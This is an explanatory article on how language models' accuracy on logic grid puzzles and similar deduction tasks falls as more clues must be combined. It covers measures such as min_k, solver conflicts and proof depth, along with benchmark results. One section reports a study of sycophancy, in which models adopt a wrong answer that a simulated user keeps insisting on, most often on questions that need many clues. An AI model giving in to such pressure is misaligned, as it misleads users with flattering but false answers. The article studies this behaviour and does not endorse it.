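# How language models' deductive accuracy changes as the number of clues grows

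## What does it mean to combine clues, and how is the difficulty measured?

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the starting statements, called premises, are true. For example, "every whale is a mammal" and "Moby Dick is a whale" together imply that Moby Dick is a mammal. That conclusion needs only two premises, but many everyday conclusions need more. Eligibility for a tax relief can depend on six conditions, and a school timetable has to satisfy dozens of requests at once.

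Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can apply one such statement correctly and still fail to reach a conclusion that follows only from many of them together. Researchers study this mostly with artificial problems about invented people and properties, so a model cannot recall the answer. A program can generate thousands of these problems and mark the replies. A popular type is the logic grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle after the question "Who owns the zebra?" in a puzzle that first appeared in 1962 (Bruun and Smart, 2025, *MultiZebraLogic*). In these puzzles a premise is called a clue, and each clue rules out some possible answers.

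### A puzzle with six clues

A logic grid puzzle is an example of a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints that forbid some combinations of values. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small one. Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each has one occupant, with a name (Eric, Peter or Arnold), a drink (milk, water or tea) and a hobby (photography, cooking or gardening), and no two occupants share any of these. The nine variables are the name, drink and hobby that belong to each house. There are six clues:

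1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. The milk drinker is Eric.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. The water drinker is Arnold.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The grid can be filled in 216 ways before any clue is applied, and no single clue comes close to determining the answer. Clue 4 alone rules out the most but still leaves 48 ways. Clues 2 and 5 each leave 72, and clues 1, 3 and 6 each leave 144.

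The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), which rules out house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. The milk is therefore in house 3, and the cook is in house 2 (clue 4). Eric drinks the milk (clue 2), so he lives in house 3. Arnold cannot live in house 1 (clue 1), so he lives in house 2 and Peter lives in house 1. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), so Peter drinks tea. The photographer is not in house 1 (clue 3) or in house 2, where the cook lives, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

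| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

This is the only arrangement that satisfies every clue, called the unique solution. To produce puzzles with a unique solution, Lin and colleagues use a generator that fills a grid at random and writes down true clues about it. It then deletes clues one by one, and a solver (a conventional program that finds every solution to a set of formally written constraints) checks each time that only one solution remains. The six clues above are all needed. Without clue 3, for instance, Peter and Eric could swap hobbies.

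Each step in the solution used one clue together with the rules of the grid and things already worked out, so nobody had to hold six clues in mind at once. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, found the same pattern in ten puzzles. Their program broke each solution into the simplest steps it could find, between 83 and 122 per puzzle, and no step had to combine two clues directly. In the nine puzzles they took from a puzzle book, fewer than a fifth of the steps used a clue, and the rest only applied grid rules to earlier results. They acknowledge that a puzzle designer could write clues that can't be used one at a time, but in ordinary puzzles combining clues mostly means carrying intermediate results forward without losing or altering any.

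So it matters whether a language model can write those results down. A model produces text one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and each new token depends on the text before it. If the model has to answer at once, it must name the occupant of house 1 without first writing that the milk is in house 3. If it writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer, each written result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it like another clue.

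Most models will write some steps on request. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, often out of the user's sight. On the 1,000 puzzles of Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o averaged 544 tokens of reasoning, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 5,346 hidden tokens. Some newer models can run with reasoning on or off. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off and at its maximum, which allows a comparison within the same model.

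### How many clues does a wrong answer survive?

Suppose someone claims that Eric drinks tea. Clue 2 rules this out, since Eric drinks milk and nobody has two drinks.

Now suppose the claim is that Peter lives in house 2. No clue mentions Peter, but if he lives there, someone else must live in house 1. It cannot be Arnold (clue 1). It cannot be Eric either, because he drinks the milk (clue 2) and the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4). The claim is therefore false, but showing this requires clues 1, 2 and 4 together.

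No two clues are enough to rule out Peter in house 2. The five clues other than clue 1 are together compatible with Peter in house 2, so every refutation has to include clue 1. Pairing clue 1 with any one of the others still leaves a way to complete the grid with Peter there.

Yang and colleagues turned this contrast into a measure, min_k. Their subject was sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, and they wanted a number for how costly such an answer is to check. Let $C$ be the set of clues and $a$ a false claim. Then

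$$\min\nolimits_k(a) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq C \text{ and } S \cup \{a\} \text{ has no solution}\,\}.$$

min_k is the size of the smallest set of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. The rules of the grid always apply and are not counted as clues. min_k is 1 for "Eric drinks tea" and 3 for "Peter lives in house 2".

The word "smallest" matters in that definition because different sets of clues can refute the same claim. Clues 1, 4, 5 and 6 also refute "Peter lives in house 2", and that argument needs all four. Once the claim is added, solver designers would call both sets minimal unsatisfiable subsets, meaning sets of statements that conflict but stop conflicting if any one is removed. min_k uses the argument with the fewest clues, whether or not a given reader would find it.

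Min_k can differ between claims about the same puzzle. In the same six-clue puzzle, "Eric lives in house 2" has a min_k of 2 (clues 2 and 6), and "Peter is the photographer" has a min_k of 4 (clues 2, 3 and 4, plus either 1 or 6). The largest puzzles of Yang and colleagues have seven houses, seven attributes and 32 or 33 clues, and each comes with one wrong answer that a single clue refutes and another that takes sixteen clues to refute. An experimenter can therefore change how many clues must be combined without changing the puzzle's text, which is impossible with a measure of the whole puzzle.

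min_k does not count the steps in the refutation or the effort of finding the right clues among the irrelevant ones. It also measures the difficulty of rejecting an answer, which can differ a great deal from the difficulty of finding one. For example, Yang and colleagues included systems of linear equations with eight unknowns, where solving takes a full elimination but a single substitution is enough to reject a wrong solution.

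### Measures of the whole problem

The number of clues is the easiest thing to count, but some clues rule out more than others, as the range from 48 to 144 remaining arrangements showed. Lin and colleagues use several types of clue. Some place a value in a house outright ("the tea drinker lives in house 3"), some say that two values do or do not belong together, and others give relative position, such as directly left, somewhere to the left, next door, or with one or two houses between. Bruun and Smart list fourteen types. They also add distractors, which are true statements that lengthen the list but are not needed for the answer, such as that the handball player knows snails are molluscs.

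More clues can mean less work. In Sudoku, the clues are the digits printed in the grid, so a puzzle with 80 clues has only one empty cell. Puzzles with the same number of clues can also take different amounts of work. In *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, Williams (2026) had a solver prove that each of two 17-clue Sudokus had only one solution. Both puzzles could be solved with the simplest techniques, but the solver recorded no iterations of its main numerical procedure for one and 16,367 for the other.

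The search space is the number of ways to fill in a puzzle before any clue is applied. With $N$ houses, there are $N!$ ways to assign the names, where $N! = N \times (N-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Every other attribute, such as the drinks, can also be assigned in $N!$ ways, so a puzzle with $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements. The puzzle above has $(3!)^3 = 6^3 = 216$. The number grows very fast, and faster with houses than with attributes. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296 arrangements, while four houses with three attributes give 13,824, although both grids have twelve cells.

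The formula for the size of the search space does not include the clues. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ arrangements, but if every clue places one value in one house, the solver only has to copy. Real benchmarks avoid such cases, but the example shows that the size of the search space bounds the work of a solver who tries every arrangement, and few people or programs do that.

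Solver conflicts come closer to measuring the work involved. *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) defines the three events that a modern solver logs. A propagation is a value the solver deduces because nothing else is possible. A decision is a guess it makes when it can deduce nothing more. A conflict occurs when the values so far make some constraint false, so the solver has to back up. Lin and colleagues ran a solver called Z3 on each of their puzzles 32 times and took the average number of conflicts. An average of zero usually means that straightforward deduction is enough, as it is for the worked puzzle, which can be solved without guessing.

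The number of conflicts depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. When Williams switched off the simplification that the solver performed before its main run, the Sudoku that had needed no iterations took 16,681 iterations, and the other took 26,353. Conflict counts also don't seem to match how hard people find a puzzle. Williams and colleagues had 67 participants attempt nonograms, picture puzzles in which numbers beside the rows and columns give the lengths of the filled runs. The rank correlation between conflicts and reported difficulty was zero. With only six puzzles, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship, and it tested people rather than language models, but the result is a reason not to treat a conflict count as a general measure of difficulty.

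### Measures of the reasoning

Proof depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion. It suits problems made of facts and if-then rules better than it suits grid puzzles. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) used it to grade their questions in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. In one of their examples, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because it is a given fact, and "Bob is green" has depth 2 because deriving it takes both rules. Where a conclusion has several proofs, they use the depth of the shallowest one.

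Proof depth does not measure how many statements a conclusion combines. If a rule has ten conditions, all stated as facts, its conclusion has depth 1 but rests on eleven statements. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) therefore separates proof depth from proof length, the number of statements that the proof uses. The two tend to rise together, along with the amount of text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses problems in which the proof needs every rule and fact. The median problem grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, and the correlation between depth and length was 0.97, so a fall in accuracy on the deeper problems could be due to either.

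Relational complexity depends on a task's most complex step, regardless of how many steps the task has. The idea comes from psychology, where *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defined it as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent in parallel to carry out that step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is complex in this sense.

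*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies the definition to language models and illustrates it with small grids of figures in which one cell is blank. If the task is only to find a figure identical to a given one, the complexity is 1. If the two known cells in the same row are enough to determine the blank cell, the complexity is 2. If the blank cell has to fit the two known cells in its row and the two in its column at the same time, it is 4.

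Input size can be a poor guide to relational complexity. Checking whether fifty molecules share a chemical formula requires keeping track of only the shared formula and the current molecule's formula, so the complexity is 2. A logic grid puzzle can also have a large min_k but low relational complexity, provided the solver works clue by clue and keeps the intermediate results. The measure's weakness is that complexity depends on the solver's strategy, as Halford and colleagues stress, and a model's strategy is often hard to observe.

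### Marking the answers

Puzzle-level accuracy is the share of puzzles in which every cell is right, while cell-level accuracy is the share of individual cells that are right. If a model solves the three-house puzzle but swaps Peter's and Arnold's drinks, seven of nine cells are correct, but the puzzle counts as failed. On Bruun and Smart's English puzzles with four houses and five attributes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 67% of the cells right but only 40% of the puzzles.

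Cell-level accuracy overstates the ability of a model that guesses, since a random arrangement of three houses gets a third of the cells right on average but solves the whole puzzle only once in 216 attempts. It can also understate ability. A model that matches every person with the right drink and hobby but shifts everyone by one house gets no cells right, though Bruun and Smart report that this rarely happens. In true-or-false tests such as the one by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, guessing earns 50%, so a score near 50% indicates no remaining deductive ability.

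Puzzle-level accuracy can be expected to fall somewhat on larger grids even if no single deduction becomes harder, because every cell must be correct. If a model filled each cell correctly 95% of the time regardless of puzzle size, and its errors were independent, it would solve 63% of puzzles with nine cells and 16% of puzzles with thirty-six. Real errors are not independent, because a value placed in the wrong house displaces another, so these percentages are only illustrative.

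## How was the drop first measured?

### Before 2025: rules, orderings and small grids

The history starts in 2020, when Clark and colleagues trained small models, called RuleTakers, only to do deduction. The training data were generated short texts, each with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, followed by true-or-false questions. A RuleTaker reads the whole text and answers without writing any steps.

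How far accuracy fell depended on the depth of the training questions. A RuleTaker model trained on questions up to depth 2 got 98.8% right at depth 2, 71.1% at depth 3, 43.4% at depth 4 and 37.2% at depth 5. Another trained up to depth 3 still got 97.6% right at depth 5. Scores below 50% are worse than guessing, probably because the task counts any statement that does not follow from the text as false, so a model that misses a long derivation tends to mark a true conclusion as false.

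In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a model to write out the proof along with the answer. It got 99.6% of the proofs right at depth 0, where the proof is just the fact itself, but only 86.4% at depth 5. The marking was strict, since a proof had to match a correct one exactly. The model still got 99.3% of the answers right at depth 5, so a test that marked only the answers would have shown almost no drop.

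They also compared two ways of producing a proof. One model wrote the whole proof in one go. The other derived a single new fact, added it to the text, and repeated this until nothing more followed. Both had trained on problems up to depth 3. At depth 5, the first model got 27.4% of the proofs right and the second 87.8%. The second only ever had to take one step at a time, because every earlier result was already in the text. When the task was to list everything that follows from a text, the first model gave the complete list 44.6% of the time on the deeper problems and the second 93.9%. The step-by-step method is wasteful, though, because it derives every possible conclusion before looking for the one in the question.

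Researchers next tested general-purpose language models. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that includes one called logical deduction. Each question gives clues about the order of some objects, such as antique vehicles from oldest to newest, and the model has to pick the one true statement from several options. The task has versions with three, five and seven objects, which can be arranged in 6, 120 and 5,040 orders. The number of options also rises from three to seven, which lowers the score from random guessing from 33% to 14%, so part of any drop in accuracy between the versions comes from the extra options.

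In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) then tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on logic grid puzzles. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as they added houses and attributes. Putting solved examples before the puzzle helped only if the examples spelled out the steps, and even then GPT-4's accuracy fell towards zero on larger grids.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. This resembles the RuleTaker model trained only to depth 2, whose drop nearly disappeared when training went one level deeper. The researchers stopped at four by four because the number of possible puzzles grows so fast, so it remained open whether larger training puzzles would have done the same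 for GPT-3.

### A thousand puzzles in 25 sizes

Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles for their study *ZebraLogic*, the source of the three-house puzzle with Peter, Arnold and Eric. They made 40 puzzles for each of the 25 combinations of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

The puzzle generator deletes clues until every remaining clue is necessary. It is more likely to delete easy types, such as a clue that places a value directly in a house, to keep the puzzles from becoming trivial. The median puzzle has 9 clues, and the average is 10.4.

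The puzzles contain no unnecessary clues, so a solver who overlooks one is left with at least two grids that fit the rest. The main measure is puzzle-level accuracy, the share of puzzles in which the whole grid is correct. Each model saw one solved example and then had to give its reasoning and a completed grid in a fixed format.

Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four classes by the size of the search space. The table shows puzzle-level accuracy, in percent, for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and two ordinary models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B.

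| Class (possible arrangements) | Puzzles | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 1,000) | 320 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| Medium (1,000 to 1 million) | 280 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Large (1 million to 10 billion) | 200 | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra-large (over 10 billion) | 200 | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 36.2 | 32.6 |

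All four models came out between July 2024 and January 2025, so their scores are no guide to what the models of 2026 can do.

The ordinary models already failed most of the medium puzzles, which have only 10 to 18 cells. A typical one has four houses with four attributes. Of the 200 extra-large puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2 and o1 solved 85. According to Lin and colleagues, most models begin to struggle at about 10 million arrangements, roughly the number for a grid of four houses and five attributes, or at 20 solver conflicts.

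Some of the failed grids were partly right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in 54.3% of all cells correctly, although it solved only 36.2% of the puzzles. The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are not strictly comparable, because Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs for o1 but ran DeepSeek-R1 once. They did this because they could not switch off the randomness in o1's output, which they did for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 was still slightly ahead on the small and medium puzzles.

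### Bigger models, more attempts and self-checks

Lin and colleagues tested whether more resources would help the ordinary models, starting with size, and found that larger models did much better on easy puzzles but barely better on the hardest ones. They compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These versions solved 39.4%, 67.8% and 81.3% of the small puzzles, and 0.7%, 10.4% and 22.5% of the medium ones. Of the 400 puzzles in the two largest classes, the smallest version solved none, and the largest, with about fifty times as many parameters, solved three.

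Lin and colleagues next drew up to 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and chose among them in different ways. In their version of majority voting, each cell entry in a grid scores points according to how often it appears across all the answers, and the grid with the highest total wins. An ideal picker, which has access to the solution, succeeds whenever at least one answer is right. In a separate test, they told GPT-4o that its answer might be incorrect and asked it to find and fix any mistakes. The puzzle-level accuracies, again in percent, were as follows.

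| Method with GPT-4o | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Ideal picker with 128 answers | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 69.1 |
| One self-check | 82.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

Voting helped a little, but going from 32 to 128 answers added nothing (37.6% overall). A reward model, trained to rate answers, did worse than voting when it chose among 32 answers (33.9%). Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model's training on chat and general instructions did not prepare it for logic.

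The ideal picker did far better. With 128 answers to choose from, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy above that of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model that scored 59.7% overall. Such a picker is more realistic than it sounds, because checking a finished grid against the clues is much faster than finding the solution. At least on the medium puzzles, GPT-4o's answers often included a correct one that the simpler selection methods missed.

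If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 2.5% per attempt on every large puzzle, 128 independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. They solved 49%, so the chance must have varied a great deal from puzzle to puzzle. On most of the extra-large puzzles, it was so small that 128 attempts never produced a correct grid.

Asking the model to check its own answer raised the overall score by 1.3 points, but a second check lowered it to 32.1%, erasing most of that gain. Lin and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o truthfully whether its grid was right or wrong. It still scored only 34.8%, so being told of a mistake rarely led it to repair the grid.

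### What o1 spent its tokens on

The largest improvement came from models that write much more before they answer. o1-preview, the early version of o1, generated about 400 hidden tokens per solver conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. At that rate, a puzzle with 15 conflicts takes about 6,000 tokens, or some 4,500 words. Above 30 conflicts, its token use levelled off even though the puzzles kept getting harder.

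Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached the most reasoning it could do at its size. That is possible, but a habit from training, or a limit that OpenAI set to control costs, would produce the same plateau. OpenAI hides the text of the reasoning, and the token counts alone don't show which explanation is right. o1-preview also usually wrote more on the puzzles it got wrong than on those it got right. The extra writing did not necessarily cause the mistakes, because harder puzzles tend to lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

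The explanations that o1-preview and o1-mini showed revealed little about how the models reasoned. Lin and colleagues read a sample and found that o1-preview's explanations were mostly complete for smaller puzzles but had many gaps for larger ones. One explanation put Bob in house 3 because he could not be in house 1, 4 or 5, but did not mention house 2, although the answer was correct. ChatGPT also displays a summary of the hidden reasoning, where they saw o1 notice contradictions and return to earlier clues. They rarely saw GPT-4o do this.

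### How far the data carry the "curse of complexity"

Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity". In the published abstract, they write that it persists when models get larger or do more computation while answering, and that this suggests "fundamental constraints in current LLM [large language model] reasoning capabilities".

The decline is clear. None of the 17 models in the main results did better in a harder class than in an easier one, and most had fallen to zero by the extra-large class. The claim that size and repeated attempts help little on the hardest puzzles is also well supported for ordinary models.

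Calling the limit "fundamental" overstates the data. On the extra-large puzzles, GPT-4o scored 0.5% and o1 scored 42.5%, and OpenAI released both models in 2024. A limit that moves so far within a year may reflect how developers trained the earlier models rather than what language models can do at all. Lin and colleagues partly concede this in their introduction, where they attribute some of the shortfall to too little computation when answering and recommend training models to reason step by step. Their results show that o1 still got worse as the puzzles grew, but not whether later models would reach a limit, or where.

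Lin and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. Solving these puzzles is an NP-complete problem. For such problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. They infer that the number of reasoning tokens a model needs may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. This argument concerns the worst case as puzzles grow without limit, and a puzzle with six houses and six attributes is small by comparison. The conventional solver inside the generator confirmed that each of the 1,000 puzzles had a single solution, so a systematic method could solve every puzzle that the models failed.

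The size classes also make it unclear how much the number of clues affects accuracy, since larger grids tend to have both more clues and more cells to fill.

### Accuracy plotted against the number of clues

Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against the search space and against solver conflicts. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) plotted it against the number of clues. They used the same 1,000 puzzles and tested Phi-4, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters.

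They mainly wanted to know whether a model does better when the prompt prescribes a way of reasoning. In one prompt, they told Phi-4 to make an assumption and follow it until it led to a contradiction. In another, they told it to build a chain of intermediate conclusions, and in two others to merge statements, each in a different way. They also used a plain prompt that didn't specify a method.

Overall, the prescribed strategies made little difference. Phi-4 solved 27.3% of the puzzles with the plain prompt and between 25.1% and 27.0% with the strategy prompts. The strategy prompts did better on the seven smallest grid sizes, where Phi-4 solved 62.9% to 65.3% of the puzzles with them and 58.6% with the plain prompt, but worse on the other eighteen sizes, where it solved 9.4% to 12.7% with them and 15.1% with the plain prompt.

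The plot by number of clues shows the same split. Accuracy with the strategy prompts tended to fall as the number of clues grew. Below 8 clues, these prompts did about as well as the plain one or better. With more clues they did worse, especially above 16, and they solved none of the puzzles with the most clues. The thresholds of 8 and 16 describe the gap between the two kinds of prompt, not points where Phi-4's accuracy suddenly drops.

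Zhang and colleagues also warn that their cap on the number of tokens the model could write may be why the strategy prompts did so badly on puzzles with many clues. They expect a higher cap to help. This is plausible, because a prompt that demands numbered steps is likely to produce a longer answer, and an answer that stops before the final grid counts as wrong even if the reasoning was good. The cap may therefore partly explain the zero at the far end of the plot. It may also partly explain why Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 93.5% of the puzzles in the seven smallest sizes but only 8.0% of the rest.

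Zhang and colleagues also ran Phi-4 on a second set of problems, TruthQuest. Each problem has three to six characters who make statements about one another, and the task is to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. With the plain prompt, Phi-4 got 65.7% of the problems right with three characters, 49.7% with four, 40.5% with five and 33.5% with six. The number of possible answers rises only from 8 to 64 over that range, so accuracy can halve even when there are few possible answers.

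## Is it the number of clues, or something that grows with it?

Accuracy depends less on the total number of clues than on how many of them the answer requires and how long the chain of deductions linking them is, although unneeded statements also lower accuracy somewhat. Most benchmarks cannot separate these effects because their puzzles grow in all these respects at once. The logic grid puzzles that Yang and colleagues generated for their study of sycophancy are typical.

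| Grid | Clues | Cells to fill | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 houses, 3 attributes | 5 or 6 | 9 | 216 |
| 5 houses, 5 attributes | 15 to 17 | 25 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 houses, 6 attributes | 23 to 25 | 36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 7 houses, 7 attributes | 32 or 33 | 49 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |

Puzzles of every size have about two clues for every three cells, so a graph of accuracy against clues would look much like one against cells. Larger puzzles also have longer text and take more steps to solve. To find out which of these lowers accuracy, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.

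### How much of the drop comes from the scoring?

All-or-nothing scoring makes puzzle-level accuracy fall on larger grids even if each cell stays equally easy. If a model gets each cell right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it solves a grid of $N$ houses and $M$ attributes with probability $p^{NM}$.

| Chance of getting a cell right | 9 cells | 16 cells | 25 cells | 36 cells |
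|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| 95% | 63% | 44% | 28% | 16% |
| 90% | 39% | 19% | 7% | 2% |

The scoring also exaggerates differences between models. A model that gets 99% of cells right solves 70% of the largest puzzles, while one that gets 90% right solves only 2%.

Real errors are not independent, as Bruun and Smart's results show. On puzzles with two houses and three attributes, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini got 70% of the cells right and solved 36% of the puzzles. If errors in the six cells were independent, it would have solved only about 12%. This is probably because, with two houses, putting one value in the wrong place forces the other out of place too. Each attribute is then entirely right or entirely wrong, and three independent attributes would give $0.7^3$, or 34% of puzzles solved.

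Even this correction is not enough for the English puzzles with four houses and five attributes, where o3-mini got 67% of the cells and 40% of the puzzles right. If errors were independent across the twenty cells, it would have solved only 0.03% of the puzzles, and if they were independent across the five attributes, about 14%. The errors must therefore cluster in some of the puzzles. In the puzzles it failed, o3-mini still got about 45% of the cells right on average, compared with 25% for a random arrangement.

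All-or-nothing scoring therefore steepens the curve, but by less than the formula suggests. It also cannot explain why cell-level accuracy falls. In the same study, o3-mini got 80% of the cells right with five houses and three attributes, and 66% with four houses and five attributes. Asking for only one value avoids the scoring problem.

### Two questions about the same puzzle

Yang and colleagues asked questions of that kind. They generated twelve puzzles, three of each size in the first table, and wrote two questions about each. One three-house puzzle includes the clue that the Swede's colour is white. Its "shallow" question is which colour the Swede has, and its "deep" question is which pet the Dane owns. The correct answers are white and a cat.

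Each question comes with a wrong answer that a simulated user will later insist on. In this example, the wrong answers are red and a dog. A question's min_k is the smallest number of clues needed to refute its wrong answer, which is 1 for red and 4 for the dog. The deep questions about the larger puzzles have a min_k of 8, 12 or 16, depending on grid size.

The two questions in each pair share the same grid and list of clues, and both ask for a single value. Any difference in the results must come from what the model has to do with the clues to answer.

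The researchers put the questions to eight models from eight developers, all with reasoning off. The user first asked the question neutrally, then pushed the wrong answer three times with lines such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". In some conversations the user only repeated the claim, and in others the user added a false argument or an emotional appeal. The researchers mainly measured the share of conversations in which the model's last reply adopted the wrong answer. Conversations in which the model gave that answer at the start did not count.

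The eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations on shallow questions and 29.7% on deep ones. Each did so more often on deep questions, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. The rate was 48.0% when refuting the wrong answer took 12 or 16 clues. The rate began to rise at different points for different models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 went from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve.

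A model might give in to pressure from the user and adopt a wrong answer even when it can work out the right one, so these rates don't directly measure deduction. Yang and colleagues therefore checked how often each model answered the same question correctly before any pressure. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on deep questions they usually got right, and 35.5% of the time on those they usually got wrong. In 70 conversations, a model's first answer was correct on a question it usually got wrong, probably because it guessed, and it still gave in 38.6% of the time. Models therefore gave in mostly when they could not work out the answer.

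The same gap appears before the user pushes any answer. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the first answer was right at each value of min_k, but they report how often it matched the wrong answer the user was about to push. This happened in none of the 1,248 conversations on shallow questions and in 194 of the 1,248 on deep ones, or 16%. Random guessing would produce that wrong answer about 21% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna gave it in 22% of its deep conversations, about as often as guessing would, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it in 3%.

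Deep questions should also be hard to answer without pressure from the user, because a set of clues that proves the right answer also rules out every wrong one, including the one the user pushes. Proving that the Dane owns a cat therefore takes at least as many clues as proving that the Dane does not own a dog.

### With reasoning switched on

The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the models with reasoning set to maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on first answers to deep questions rose from 24.4% to 98.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 69.9% to 100.0%. Neither model adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle.

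Claude Sonnet 5's 100% figure covers only the questions it finished. Its replies to 14 problems, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, ran past the 64,000-token limit, and Yang and colleagues left them out instead of marking them wrong. Such omissions also affect the adoption rates. Claude Sonnet 5's rate on deep questions fell from 19.2% to zero overall, but by only 7.8 points among conversations it completed in both settings, because it had given in most often in the conversations that later dropped out. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell by 12.5 points on either count, so its improvement is more reliable evidence.

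### What the matched pairs can and cannot separate

The comparison within each pair is not confounded, but the rise from 4 to 16 clues is confounded by grid size. Every question with a min_k of 16 is about a grid with seven houses and 32 or 33 clues, while every question with a min_k of 4 is about a grid with three houses. The bigger grid could be responsible for part of the rise. Asking questions with a min_k of 4, 8, 12 and 16 about the same seven-house puzzle would settle whether it is.

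Even within a pair, the deep question takes more steps as well as more clues, so the design cannot separate their effects. The shallow question is also close to a lookup, since one clue states the answer. The result shows that models do much worse when they have to deduce an answer than when they can read it off, with everything else in the puzzle unchanged, but it does not show how much each additional clue lowers accuracy.

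The same study's systems of equations, by contrast, are hard to solve but easy to check. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of them. It agreed with the user at some point in 27.6% of conversations, but accepted the wrong solution at the end in only 1.2%. Across the eight models, this final rate ranged from zero to 15.0%. How often models adopt a wrong answer thus depends heavily on how hard it is to check, and a model can reject a wrong answer without being able to find the right one.

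### When more clues make a problem easier

In Sudoku, adding clues to a fixed grid raises accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of clues were itself the obstacle. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 15 puzzle types and adjusted each one until a reference model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The easy Sudoku puzzles ended up with 41 printed digits and the hard ones with 33, which left the model 48 empty cells to reason about instead of 40.

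In seven of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size did not grow from easy to hard. The difficulty levels still applied to other models. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 model-task combinations.

In one of their puzzle types, the task is to decide which of several variables are true so that every statement in a list holds. The harder puzzles of this type did have more statements, with 115 to 170 compared with 36 to 54 in the easy ones. But the number of variables also rose, from 9 to 14, so the search space again grew along with the number of statements, from 512 to 16,384 possible combinations.

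The method used to generate puzzles can also distort a curve plotted against the number of clues. Williams assembled 500 Sudokus for every clue count from 17 to 80. Those with up to 23 clues start from an existing collection of puzzles, and the rest from completed grids with digits removed. Williams warns that a change in difficulty between 23 and 24 clues could come from the switch in method.

Having more evidence than they need may help language models too, at least in a related kind of problem. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in the style of the Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in a little-known language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. This is inference from examples, not strict deduction. Two annotators counted the grammatical features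 in 64 puzzles that had exactly enough examples to work out the rule.

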